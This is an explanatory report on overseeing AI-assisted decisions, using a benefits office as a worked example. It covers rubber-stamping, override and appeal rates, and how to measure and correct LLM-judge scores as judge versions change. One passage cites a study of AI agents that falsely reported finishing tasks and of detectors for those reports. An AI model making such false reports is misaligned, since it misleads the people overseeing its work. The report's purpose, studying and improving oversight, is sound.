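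The review also shows that the override rate is a poor guide to whether overrides are appropriate. In one intensive-care study, clinicians overrode 97.1% of alerts about patients' kidney function, and a pharmacist judged 87.5% of those overrides appropriate. In an outpatient study, clinicians overrode fewer alerts (78.2%), but a physician judged only 29.4% of those overrides appropriate. Clinicians also override some alerts for reasons unrelated to the patient. For example, *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert that goes off when a physician opens a medication review before the pharmacist has finished. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that frequent false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss the alerts that matter.

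### Over-reliance on automated advice

Staff may also get into the habit of accepting the system's output. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong treatment recommendations did the most visible damage when they came with simple, easily understood explanations.

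*The HITL Rubber Stamp Problem* (Pan, 2026; "HITL" means "human in the loop") reports similar figures from a 2024 Harvard Business School study of 228 evaluators. Those who saw AI recommendations were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with them than a control group, and written rationales added another 5 points. Pan concludes that the human reviewer had become a rubber stamp. The figures alone don't establish that, because agreeing more often with advice is an improvement when the advice is right. The mammogram experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers knew which suggestions were wrong.

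Besides inattention, staff priorities can be a problem. In a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which the EDPS also describes, 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Those who received AI advice were no more likely to follow it when the system was designed to reduce bias, and staff tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

The EDPS groups such problems under twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight. The examples from the benefits office are invented.

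| Concerns | Mistaken assumption | How it could fail in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | A new type of claim arrives |
| Technology | It will hand unusual cases to a person | It gives a routine answer on a contradictory file |
| Interaction | Automation does not influence human judgement | Caseworkers look only for evidence that supports the recommendation |
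| Interaction | A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Caseworkers sign whatever appears |
| Interaction | Reviewers have the authority to decide | Managers discourage overrides |
| Interaction | People and machines work better together | Caseworkers skip checks they believe the software has done |
| Interaction | Reviewers have adequate means to override | Accepting takes one click and changing takes six screens |
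| Interaction | Explanations improve oversight | A fluent explanation makes a wrong refusal look sound |
| Interaction | Oversight can make up for the system's faults | The office buys a poor assistant and relies on caseworkers to correct it |
| People | Reviewers know what to do | Nobody has explained when to override |
| People | They are able to do it | Tired caseworkers have to spot rare errors |
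| People | They have fitting intentions | Targets reward speed over correct decisions |

The EDPS illustrates each assumption with a real case or a study. These examples are good evidence that the assumptions can fail, but not of how often they do. One case is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Many employees processed notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

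### Does a low override rate prove rubber-stamping?

Some consultants and software vendors take a low override rate to mean that nobody is reviewing properly. 4Spot Consulting's *How to Measure Human Oversight in AI-Powered Recruiting* (2026) calls a rate between 10% and 30% healthy for most recruiting tools and treats anything below 10% as a sign that recruiters accept AI decisions without really reviewing them. It offers no evidence for these figures. Kovrr, a software vendor, says that a rate near zero means either the model is perfect or the reviewer is absent, and that the second is more common.

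The 10% rule is not a reliable test of review quality, because the override rate also depends on how often the assistant is wrong. A caseworker who catches every error and never overrides a correct recommendation has an override rate equal to the assistant's error rate. If the assistant is wrong on 4% of claims, that caseworker overrides 4% and fails the test. Now suppose the assistant is wrong on 40% of claims, and caseworkers catch 40% of the errors and wrongly override 5% of the correct recommendations. Their override rate is 19%, which is within the "healthy" range, but 24% of all decisions contain an uncaught error.

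A low override rate can be strong evidence that caseworkers are missing errors if the office also knows the error rate. Caught errors cannot outnumber overrides, so the share of errors caught is at most the override rate divided by the error rate (*O*/*e*). If a second review finds that 10% of the assistant's original recommendations were wrong and caseworkers override only 1% of recommendations, they are catching at most a tenth of the errors.

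Staff who rarely override a system may be short of time or afraid of repercussions rather than careless. Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into groups that received different levels of help. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics suggested that clerks overrode it in just under 1 in 100 cases. The report attributes this low rate mostly to lack of time, but also to fear of repercussions. AP cites research in which a trainer had warned staff that the ministry would check any corrections and that they would have to explain themselves. Telling those clerks to read more carefully would not have given them more time or removed their fear.

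Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, according to an external audit that the EDPS cites. Overriding the other 5% could be reasonable if the system is rarely wrong. The EDPS says only that such agreement raises questions about how independent the officers' judgement is. AP likewise treats the frequency of overrides as a starting point for further investigation.

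An office also cannot safely borrow an override rate from elsewhere. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (2026) found that hospitals with similar use of their pumps' safety software still had markedly different override rates. A borrowed rate can do harm if managers turn it into a target. If an assistant is wrong on 4% of claims and caseworkers already catch every error, they could reach a 10% override rate only by changing 150 correct recommendations a week.

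## What do appeals reveal about wrong decisions?

Appeals can uncover mistakes that staff missed, because the people who appeal know their own case and have a reason to dispute the result. Appeals supply two of the signals listed earlier, the appeal rate and the reversal rate. If the benefits office refuses 600 claims in a week, claimants appeal 60, and the appeals body overturns 36, the appeal rate is 10% (60 of 600 appealable decisions) and the reversal rate is 60% (36 of 60 appeals).

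Neither figure is an error rate. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so a 60% reversal rate is a poor guide to the other 540 refusals. A reversal may also rest on new evidence, such as a missing bank statement sent in with the appeal, even though the refusal was reasonable on the file the caseworker had. The figures also leave out wrongly granted claims, which hardly anyone appeals.

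A low appeal rate may only mean that people don't know they can appeal, or don't know there is a decision. In WISeR, a US pilot programme, private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, will cover certain treatments. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that in February 2026 the agency that runs Medicare wrote to the company handling Arizona after learning that the company had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients. A low number of appeals from Arizona that month would not have been evidence that the decisions were good.

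### How many denials were wrong?

In the largest public dataset on appeals against insurers, the appeal and overturn rates do little to establish how many denials were wrong. The data cover Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, whose insurers require prior authorization, or advance approval, for many treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), published by the US health policy research organisation KFF, found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those. Insurers therefore reversed about 380,000 denials, or 9.3% of the total.

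The share of denials that were wrong is *E* = *ar* + (1 − *a*)*q*, where *a* is the appeal rate, *r* is the reversal rate and *q* is the error rate among denials that nobody appealed. This formula counts every reversal as an error and every upheld denial as correct. The appeal data contain no information about *q*, so *E* could be anywhere from 9.3%, if none of the unappealed denials were wrong, to 97.8%, if all of them were. The remaining 2.2% are the denials that insurers upheld on appeal.

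Even that range depends on what counts as an error. KFF points out that a high reversal rate may mean the original request lacked required documents. If missing documents explained half of the reversals, and those denials counted as correct, the range would become 4.6% to 93.1%. An insurer can also wrongly uphold its own denial.

KFF's figures for traditional Medicare, the government-run version, suggest that the reversal rate can depend heavily on which denials people appeal. In 2022, providers or patients appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals. For medical equipment such as powered wheelchairs, they appealed only 1.5% of denials but won 63.9% of the appeals. This pattern would result if people appealed equipment denials only when they had an excellent case. But the services differ in other ways, and hospital outpatient treatment doesn't fit the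 pattern. Its denials were appealed less often than those for ambulance transport (6.6%), but the appeals also succeeded less often (22.2%).

### Auditing the denials that nobody appealed

The range can be narrowed by measuring *q* directly, which means having an expert re-decide a random sample of unappealed denials. Suppose such an audit of the Medicare Advantage denials found that 20% of the sample were wrong. The table shows how much different sample sizes would narrow the range, allowing two standard errors for chance.

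| Unappealed denials audited | Likely error rate among them | Likely error rate among all denials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 9.3% to 97.8% |
| 100 | 12% to 28% | 19.9% to 34.1% |
| 400 | 16% to 24% | 23.4% to 30.5% |
| 1,600 | 18% to 22% | 25.2% to 28.8% |

Auditing the first hundred cases cuts the range from 88 percentage points to 14, but only if the sample is random. An audit of cases that somebody already found suspicious would overstate *q*. The auditors should also wait until the deadline for appeals has passed, or some of the denials they treat as unappealed will later be appealed.

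The benefits office already checks some refusals that nobody appealed, because its senior caseworker re-examines 100 random decisions a week. If the office refuses 600 of its 2,500 weekly claims, about 24 of those 100 decisions will be refusals, and after 12 weeks the caseworker will have checked about 260 unappealed refusals. The office could add more refusals to the sample to get an answer sooner, but it should keep checking grants as well.

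The auditors also need to define an error the same way the appeals body does, or at least know how the two definitions differ. It would be sensible to record both whether each refusal was right given what was on file and whether the claimant was in fact entitled. The first measures how well the assistant and the caseworker did their job. The second also picks up claimants who lost money because nobody asked them for a missing document.

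### Comparing reversal rates

A later analysis, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), put the Medicare Advantage reversal rate for 2025 at 67%. This figure is based on percentages that six large insurers, with 69% of enrolment, posted on their own websites, and it excludes urgent requests. The 80.7% figure for 2024 was based on counts that insurers submitted to the government for all their contracts, so the difference between the two doesn't show that the rate fell.

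KFF also had to weight the 2025 percentages by enrolment, because insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals. The weighting alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose two insurers have equal enrolment. One decides 900 appeals and reverses the denial in 90% of them, and the other decides 100 and reverses 40%. Together they reverse 850 of 1,000 denials, or 85%, but the average weighted by enrolment is 65%.

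The appeals process also affects the reversal rate. KFF found rates of 47% in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in the federally run marketplace for individual insurance. In Medicare Advantage, unlike in these two markets, any denial that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer. A government inspector has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to review their denials more carefully on the first appeal. A higher reversal rate may therefore result from more careful review on appeal, even if the initial decisions are no worse.

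Appeals data from online platforms cover far more decisions. EU law gives users a right to contest decisions about their posts and accounts, and the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems. The platforms reversed about 30% of these, but the rate varied widely between platforms. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, one individual's analysis of the platforms' filings for the second half of 2025, Maynard calculated rates from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. Platforms define complaints differently and report their own results, so we can't use these figures to rank them by accuracy.

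An outside body can avoid the problem of platforms judging themselves, but only if it sees the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent organisation that settles disputes between users and social media platforms. Its *Transparency Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026.

| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Upheld the platform after reviewing the content | 1,193 |
| Overturned the platform after reviewing the content | 1,714 |
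| Ruled for the user by default because the platform sent no content | 7,378 |

The centre overturned the platform's decision in 59% of the 2,907 disputes where it saw the content. Counting default rulings as reversals would raise this to 88%, but a default ruling is evidence of poor cooperation, not of a wrong decision. Most of the defaults concerned suspended accounts. The centre saw the content in fewer than 150 suspension cases and overturned only 35% of those decisions. Maynard's figure of 85.5% for out-of-court disputes decided against platforms may have the same flaw, if the platforms included default rulings in their filings.

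### Separating automated decisions from human ones

All these datasets mix automated and human decisions. KFF's figures cover denials however the insurer reached them, and the Commission and Appeals Centre Europe don't separate decisions by software from those by human moderators. The reversal rates above therefore don't measure how well an AI system performs. A bill before the US Congress would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI.

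Some platform reports from 2026 give separate figures for automated moderation. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected them for eight large platforms. Precision is the share of the items a system acted on that broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that it acted on. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% and a precision of 96%, but a recall of 52%. Accuracy can be high when recall is low because most posts break no rules, so a system that misses half of the rule-breaking posts can still be right about almost all posts. Appeals by people whose posts a platform removed provide evidence only about precision. Appeals reveal a missed post only if somebody reports it and then contests the platform's refusal to act.

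Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that automated systems dealt with 93.8% of violating content on TikTok without prior human review, and that 97.6% of those decisions later proved accurate, which implies an error rate of 2.4%. Appeals provide a rough check on that rate. By Maynard's count, TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of 15.4 million complaints in the same half-year, or about 7.1 million decisions. Trujillo and colleagues compared the number of actions TikTok took on its own initiative under its own rules in two sources that should match, and found 259 million in TikTok's report and 169 million in the EU's public database. The reversals come to 2.8% of the first total and 4.2% of the second, both above 2.4%, even though appeals should find only some of the errors. Complaints also cover human decisions and actions from earlier months, so this doesn't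 prove TikTok's figure wrong, but it is a reason to ask how the company checked its accuracy.

According to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, 152.6 million of them by automation, and reinstated 8.4 million. TikTok therefore reversed at most 5.5% of its automated removals, if all the reinstated videos had been removed by automation, and at most 37% of its other removals, if none had. Separate reinstatement totals for automated and other removals would give the actual rates.

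Labels that say whether a decision was automated are sometimes unreliable. Trujillo and colleagues found that X marked nearly all its database entries as not automated, although it had acted on the posts almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but labelled no database entries as fully automated. To compare automated and human decisions, an organisation has to record how it made each decision at the time it made it.

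WISeR, Medicare's experiment with AI in prior authorization, looks like a better source because every request goes through a company that Medicare invited to use AI. However, a clinician must review every denial, so even complete appeal figures would measure the software and the clinician together. The program began in six states in January 2026. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes documents that the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing the government. Two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them denied more than it approved.

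The closest thing to a separate figure comes from Texas, where about 62% of requests were approved initially and the total rose to 84% after a physician reviewed the rest. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* attributes these numbers to the *Washington Post*. They imply that physicians approved roughly 58% of the requests that were not approved at first. That is a very high rate of disagreement if software alone did the initial review, but staff may have taken part, and the requesting doctors may have sent more documents before the physician review.

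Appeals will catch only some of the remaining errors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model*, a doctor can resubmit a denied request, and the regular appeals process applies to denied claims for payment. If a patient gives up on the treatment after the first refusal, there may never be a resubmission or an appeal to count. Under the rules of CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the companies lose their payment for a denial overturned on resubmission or appeal. That gives them a reason to avoid denials that people will contest, but a wrong denial that nobody contests can still earn them money unless an audit finds it. In June, House Democrats complained that CMS had not released comprehensive data and asked when it would share the findings of its first audit, according to Becker's *31 House Democrats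 press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*.

### What to track besides the totals

The time from appeal to ruling matters both to the person waiting and to anyone using appeals to monitor the system. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average. An average can hide a few very long waits, which is why the letter published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) requested the full spread of WISeR's decision times as well as the average and median. Because of the delay, this month's reversals concern decisions made months ago, possibly by an older version of the system. The benefits office should group appeals by the date of the original decision and show how many are still pending. Otherwise, the newest decisions will seem to have the fewest reversals because many of their appeals haven't been decided yet.

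The office should also know who appeals. Three campaigning organisations brought about half of the cases in which Appeals Centre Europe reviewed and ruled on content that platforms had left up, so the reversal rate for such content depends heavily on what those groups chose to send. Suppose claimants at the benefits office appeal 15% of refusals in the north and 3% in the south, but the audit finds the same error rate among unappealed refusals in both regions. People in the south probably find it harder to appeal, perhaps because an advice centre has closed.

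Each reversal needs a recorded reason because different causes need different remedies. A misread rule calls for a change to the assistant or to staff training, while a missing document may call for a clearer application form. If the office missed a deadline and lost by default, it learns nothing about the assistant from the reversal. US insurers do not have to publish their reasons, so KFF could not tell wrong denials from those caused by incomplete requests.

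A ruling does not always lead to a correction. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on cases from the three organisations and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. The office should record when it paid a successful claimant and look for other people with the same problem. In the earlier sample record, a claimant won because the caseworker had wrongly counted a compensation payment as savings. If a search finds 40 refusals with the same mistake and only three of those claimants appealed, the office owes the other 37 a new decision. The share of such cases that it finds and corrects is worth reporting next to the reversal rate.

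## Why should fixed rule checks be kept apart from scores given by a model?

A deterministic check, or fixed rule, gives the same verdict every time it runs on the same record. A score from a judge model is an estimate, and its errors can change whenever somebody changes the judge. If the benefits office merges the two into one quality figure, a change in the judge can look like a change in the assistant or hide a real change in the assistant.

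The office can write a rule for anything a program can decide exactly, such as whether a refusal letter states a ground, whether the savings add up to the stated total, or whether a passage quoted from the file appears there, but not for whether an explanation is clear or the evidence supports the conclusion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed using language models as judges partly because rules for assessing open-ended answers are so hard to write. The judge would receive the claim file, the assistant's output and written criteria, and return a score.

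| Check | Type | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The letter states a ground for refusal | Rule | The ground is "see file" |
| The savings add up to the stated total | Rule | The total includes a payment that the law excludes |
| The quoted passage occurs in the file | Rule | The next sentence reverses its meaning |
| The explanation is clear | Judge | It is clear and wrong |
| The evidence supports the conclusion | Judge | The judge misreads a bank statement just as the assistant did |

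The savings check is exact but tests the wrong thing. It would have passed the wrongful refusal in the earlier sample record, where the caseworker chose the wrong payments to add. Rules can also raise false alarms. The quotation check may fail a correct quotation if a scanned letter splits a word across two lines. But anyone can read a rule, run it again and see why it failed, and its errors stay the same until somebody edits the rule or the record format changes.

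A model judge is not equivalent to a fixed rule, even when it is set to give repeatable answers. *DTScribe* (2026) describes a reporting tool that uses a judge to check facts extracted by another model. It warns that a judge with deterministic settings can still produce stable verdicts that differ from those of human experts. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) lists three documented systematic biases, which lead judges to favour an answer because of its position, its length or its origin in the judge's own model family. Length bias might lead a judge to pass long refusals too easily, and bias towards its own family might lead it to overlook the mistakes of an assistant built on a related model.

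### Most of a good judge's flags can be wrong

Suppose the office uses a judge to flag faulty outputs, meaning those whose evidence does not support the recommendation. The judge's sensitivity is the share of faulty outputs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound outputs that it passes. To measure either, people have to label some outputs themselves.

Over four weeks the assistant handles 10,000 claims, and 2% of its outputs are faulty. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The provider then updates the judge, and its specificity falls to 92%.

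| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs flagged, of 200 | 180 | 180 |
| Sound outputs flagged, of 9,800 | 490 | 784 |
| All flags | 670 (6.7%) | 964 (9.6%) |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 73% | 81% |

Even before the update, 73% of the flags are wrong, because sound outputs outnumber faulty ones by 49 to 1. After the update, the number of flags rises by 44%, even though the assistant has not changed.

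If the office knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can work back to the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. The report used the same formula earlier to estimate the assistant's error rate from overrides, with the caseworker in place of the judge. Before the update, it gives a fault rate of (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 2%. After the update, it still gives 2% if the office uses the new specificity. If the office keeps using 95%, it gives 5.5%, and the office will think that faults have nearly tripled.

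Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, present a corrected confidence interval that accounts for sampling error in both the judged outputs and the human labels. They simulated a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, using 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels per simulation. A 95% interval based on the raw scores almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few accuracy values where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

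### How many human labels does a judge save?

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's average score without estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of outputs, and the office subtracts the judge's average error in that sample from the judge's average score over all outputs.

Suppose the senior caseworker labels 400 of the 10,000 outputs. The judge flagged 28 of these 400, or 7%, but the caseworker finds 10 faulty, or 2.5%. The judge's rate was therefore 4.5 percentage points too high in the sample. Subtracting this from its rate of 6.7% for all the outputs gives an estimated fault rate of 2.2%.

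A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts:

estimate = human rate in sample + *λ* × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in sample)

This is ordinary PPI when *λ* = 1 and does not use the judge's scores when *λ* = 0. PPI++ sets *λ* to the value that minimises sampling error, so a poor judge gets little weight.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference (PPI) is more precise than the older sensitivity and specificity correction unless the judge is perfect. They then tested the methods with two judges on people's choices between chatbot answers, using three pairs of chatbots with 414 to 494 comparisons each. The methods could use human labels for only 10% of the comparisons. Across 1,000 random splits, PPI++ gave 90% confidence intervals that averaged 0.27 to 0.30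 wide. The sensitivity and specificity correction gave intervals that averaged 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is nearly useless for a share between 0 and 1. But the 41 to 49 human labels alone would have given an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the judges don't seem to have saved any labelling here.

The benefits office can use Chen and colleagues' variance formulas to estimate how much human labelling its own judge would save. The table shows how many randomly chosen outputs people would have to label to measure a 2% fault rate to within one percentage point (two standard errors). It assumes the judge has scored a very large number of outputs.

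| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | About 780 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | About 2,700 |
| PPI | About 1,950 |
| PPI++ | About 610 |

Two of the three methods that use the judge need more labels than a method that ignores it. The judge wrongly flags 490 sound outputs for every 200 faulty ones, so measuring its errors takes more work than measuring the faults directly. The third method, PPI++, saves a little over a fifth of the labels, or just under two weeks' work at 100 labels a week.

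Lee and colleagues also compared their correction with using the same number of human labels alone. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to make the correction more precise than the human labels. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, one of the cheaper judges was accurate enough. An office would have to find out which benchmark its own task resembles.

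The older correction has one advantage for monitoring. Lee and colleagues show that it remains unbiased when the true fault rate changes, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. PPI becomes biased if the labels come from a period with a different fault rate. Suppose that when 2% of outputs are faulty, the judge overestimates the fault rate by an average of 4.7 points, which the office subtracts. If the fault rate rises to 10% and the office still subtracts 4.7 points, the judge will flag 13.5% of outputs and PPI will give an estimate of 8.8%. The office can avoid this bias by using labels from the same weeks as the outputs, which its weekly random sample already provides.

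In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) collected 45,796 ratings that workers had given to AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. A rating of 7 or more on the nine-point scale meant that a response was usable without edits. They ran 33 judge configurations from six model families on 4,501 of these ratings. Workers accepted 61.1% of the responses, while the judges' acceptance rates ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, depending on the configuration.

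Most of the judges were better at ranking responses than at deciding which ones were acceptable. When workers had rated two responses to the same task differently, 25 of the 33 configurations put them in the workers' order at least 60% of the time, counting ties as half right. The best configuration scored 65.8% on this measure, compared with 64.3% for a simple statistical model based on word frequencies. An average score close to the workers' did not guarantee good decisions about acceptability. One judge's mean was only 0.12 points above theirs, yet it accepted 78.4% of responses.

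Lyu and Thompson then tested whether judge scores could reduce the number of worker ratings needed to estimate the average rating or the share of acceptable responses. In their main test, the typical sampling error was the same as with human ratings alone, and the confidence intervals were wider at every sample size they tried. Other versions brought small gains at most. Each response had only one worker's rating, so some of the disagreement between judges and workers may come from the workers' own inconsistency, and judges may do better on tasks with clearer answers. Lyu and Thompson also cite a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

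### What happens when the judge changes

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* said in 2023 that absolute scores were likely to fluctuate if the judge model changed. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured this by having old and new versions of three judges score the same research proposals. The new version of Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new version of Mistral-Small gave the same score to 93% of the proposals, and 59% of the top-ranked group changed. It still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so someone reading only the explanations might not have noticed that most of the scores were identical.

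Newer judges were not consistently stricter. In a later comparison, GPT-5.5 scored the proposals 0.73 standard deviations lower than GPT-5.4 did. An office therefore can't predict whether a new judge will raise or lower scores, so it can't adjust for the change in advance.

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge with about 200 calls on known cases before using it. If more than half of the scores are identical, or the judge barely separates good cases from bad ones, the office should not use it. If the ranking of the cases has changed more than it does when the same judge scores them twice, the office should rescore its old cases or keep the old judge. If the scores are only higher or lower overall, recalibration may be enough. The thresholds are provisional because Zhang and Yang chose them after seeing much of their data. The test gave sensible diagnoses on two later pairs of judges,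 and a larger sample confirmed one of those diagnoses.

A provider can also update a judge without announcing it. To detect this, Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, keeps a fixed set of human-labelled cases, called anchors, and has the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. The assistant cannot affect these old cases, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge must have changed.

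Li tested this by switching from one Gemini model to another partway through a stream of 1,200 outputs. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every five outputs, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 outputs, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs for each type of output. Too few anchors can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. When Li made the judge harsher, the method with the smaller set wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot answers. Rescoring anchors requires more judge calls but no extra caseworker time, so the office can do it often.

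Anchors cannot show how the judge performs on new kinds of claim. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a judge's agreement with people can fall when the cases change, even if the judge stays the same. A judge's errors can also depend on which model produced the output. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions where the first was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. One judge's raw scores put the first model 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity put it 33 points behind, because the judge was much worse at assessing that model's answers. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put the first model ahead but overstated its lead.

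The office should therefore relabel a sample whenever the judge's model, the judge's instructions or the assistant's model changes. Old labels remain useful if the new judge can rescore the outputs they cover, but some fresh labels are needed to cover current claims. The instructions count as part of the judge. *MOSS* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for search and recommendations, reports that a judge prompt tuned for one model did not transfer to others. The reference labels should come from people. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a model had labelled 39 of the 54 code-quality cases, so the reported agreement was mostly with another model, which the paper acknowledges as a weakness.

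### Why a blended score hides problems

Suppose the office averages the share of outputs that pass every rule with the judge's mean score. In March, 99% of outputs pass and the judge's mean score is 0.80, so the blended score is 0.895. In April, the pass rate falls to 94% because the assistant has started citing a repealed regulation. The provider also updates the judge that month, and its mean score rises to 0.85 even though the outputs have not improved. The blended score is still 0.895, although 125 more claims a week now fail a rule.

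Changing the weights would not solve this, because any average lets a good judge score make up for a missing ground of refusal. A claimant needs that ground to appeal, however well the rest of the letter reads. Averaging also combines two kinds of evidence that call for different responses. When a case fails a rule, someone can open it and find the defect, whereas most of the judge's flags in the office's example are wrong.

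Rule checks and scores from a model judge should be kept apart even though they often agree. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of AI agents that use computers, the rankings of ten models on 1,147 rule checks and on 2,137 checks scored by a judge had a correlation of 0.90. Such agreement is one argument for blending the results, but a deployer mostly watches one system over time, and the judge's scores can rise or fall overall without changing the order of the models. The correlation is also known only because the developers kept the two sets of results apart.

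The office's report could look like this, using the judge update from the earlier example. The rule failures are invented.

| Result over four weeks | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Rule set | 7 | 7 |
| No ground for refusal stated | 6 of 2,400 refusals | 5 of 2,400 refusals |
| Quoted passage not in file | 31 of 10,000 outputs | 34 of 10,000 outputs |
| Judge version | 5 | 6 |
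| Flagged by the judge | 670 of 10,000 outputs | 964 of 10,000 outputs |
| Estimated faulty, after correction | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The rule failures and the corrected rate are steady, so the rise in flags probably came from the judge. In practice, the corrected rates would need confidence intervals and would rarely match so closely. *DEMM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the records that AI agents leave, requires any results from a judge to be reported with the model family, the prompt version, how much repeated judgements vary, the share of malformed outputs, and how often judges disagreed or abstained. Fiedler would add sensitivity and specificity, each with a confidence interval.

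The alerts should be separate too. The office should stop any letter that lacks a ground for refusal, and look for a software fault if there is a cluster of them. A single flag from the judge is weak evidence, so the office should base judge alerts on the rate of flags over a period, and compare raw rates only within one judge version. When the judge changes, the office should run both versions on the same labelled cases and start a new baseline.

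### Using both to choose cases for review

Rules and judges can still be used together to choose which claims get a second look. They detect different faults, so using both should catch more than either alone. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) offers some support for this in a study of AI agents that wrongly reported having finished a task. When each method could flag 5% of cases, a small trained classifier found 51% of these false reports and a judge found 6%, but each caught some that the other missed. The classifier was not a fixed rule, so this is only indirect evidence for pairing a judge with rules.

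*PINSIEVE* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a triage system at Pinterest in which a model scores images and text that simpler filters could not settle. Items with a low score pass automatically, and human reviewers see the rest. Compared with the previous system, the share passed automatically rose from about 20% to 42%, with a slightly lower estimated miss rate. Review productivity rose by 25.7%. Pinterest staff reported these figures about their own system, but the results come from live operation rather than a stored dataset.

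Triage makes measurement harder because people label mostly suspicious cases. Pinterest's reviewers therefore also check a sample of the items that passed, and the system logs each item's chance of selection. If an item had a 1 in 25 chance of being selected, a fault found in it counts as 25 faults.

Suppose the benefits office has time for 60 extra reviews a week. It reviews the 40 claims that failed a rule and the 20 others with the worst judge scores, and finds 18 faulty outputs. The senior caseworker also checks a random 100 of the remaining 2,440 claims and finds 2 more faulty outputs. Each claim in that sample represents 24.4 claims, so the office estimates about 67 faulty outputs among 2,500, or 2.7%. Pooling the reviews would give 20 out of 160, or 12.5%. The estimate of 2.7% is rough because most of it rests on two cases, so the office should combine several weeks of results before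 drawing conclusions.

Each record already holds the rule results and judge score, and it should also give the reason for selecting the case. The office can then reorder its review queue without changing its quality figures, and check which rules and judge scores help find real faults. The judge should not make the final decision on a claim. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends using judges mainly for screening or for testing new versions, not to give final certification of high-stakes decisions.

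## How do outputs lose their traceable link to sources?

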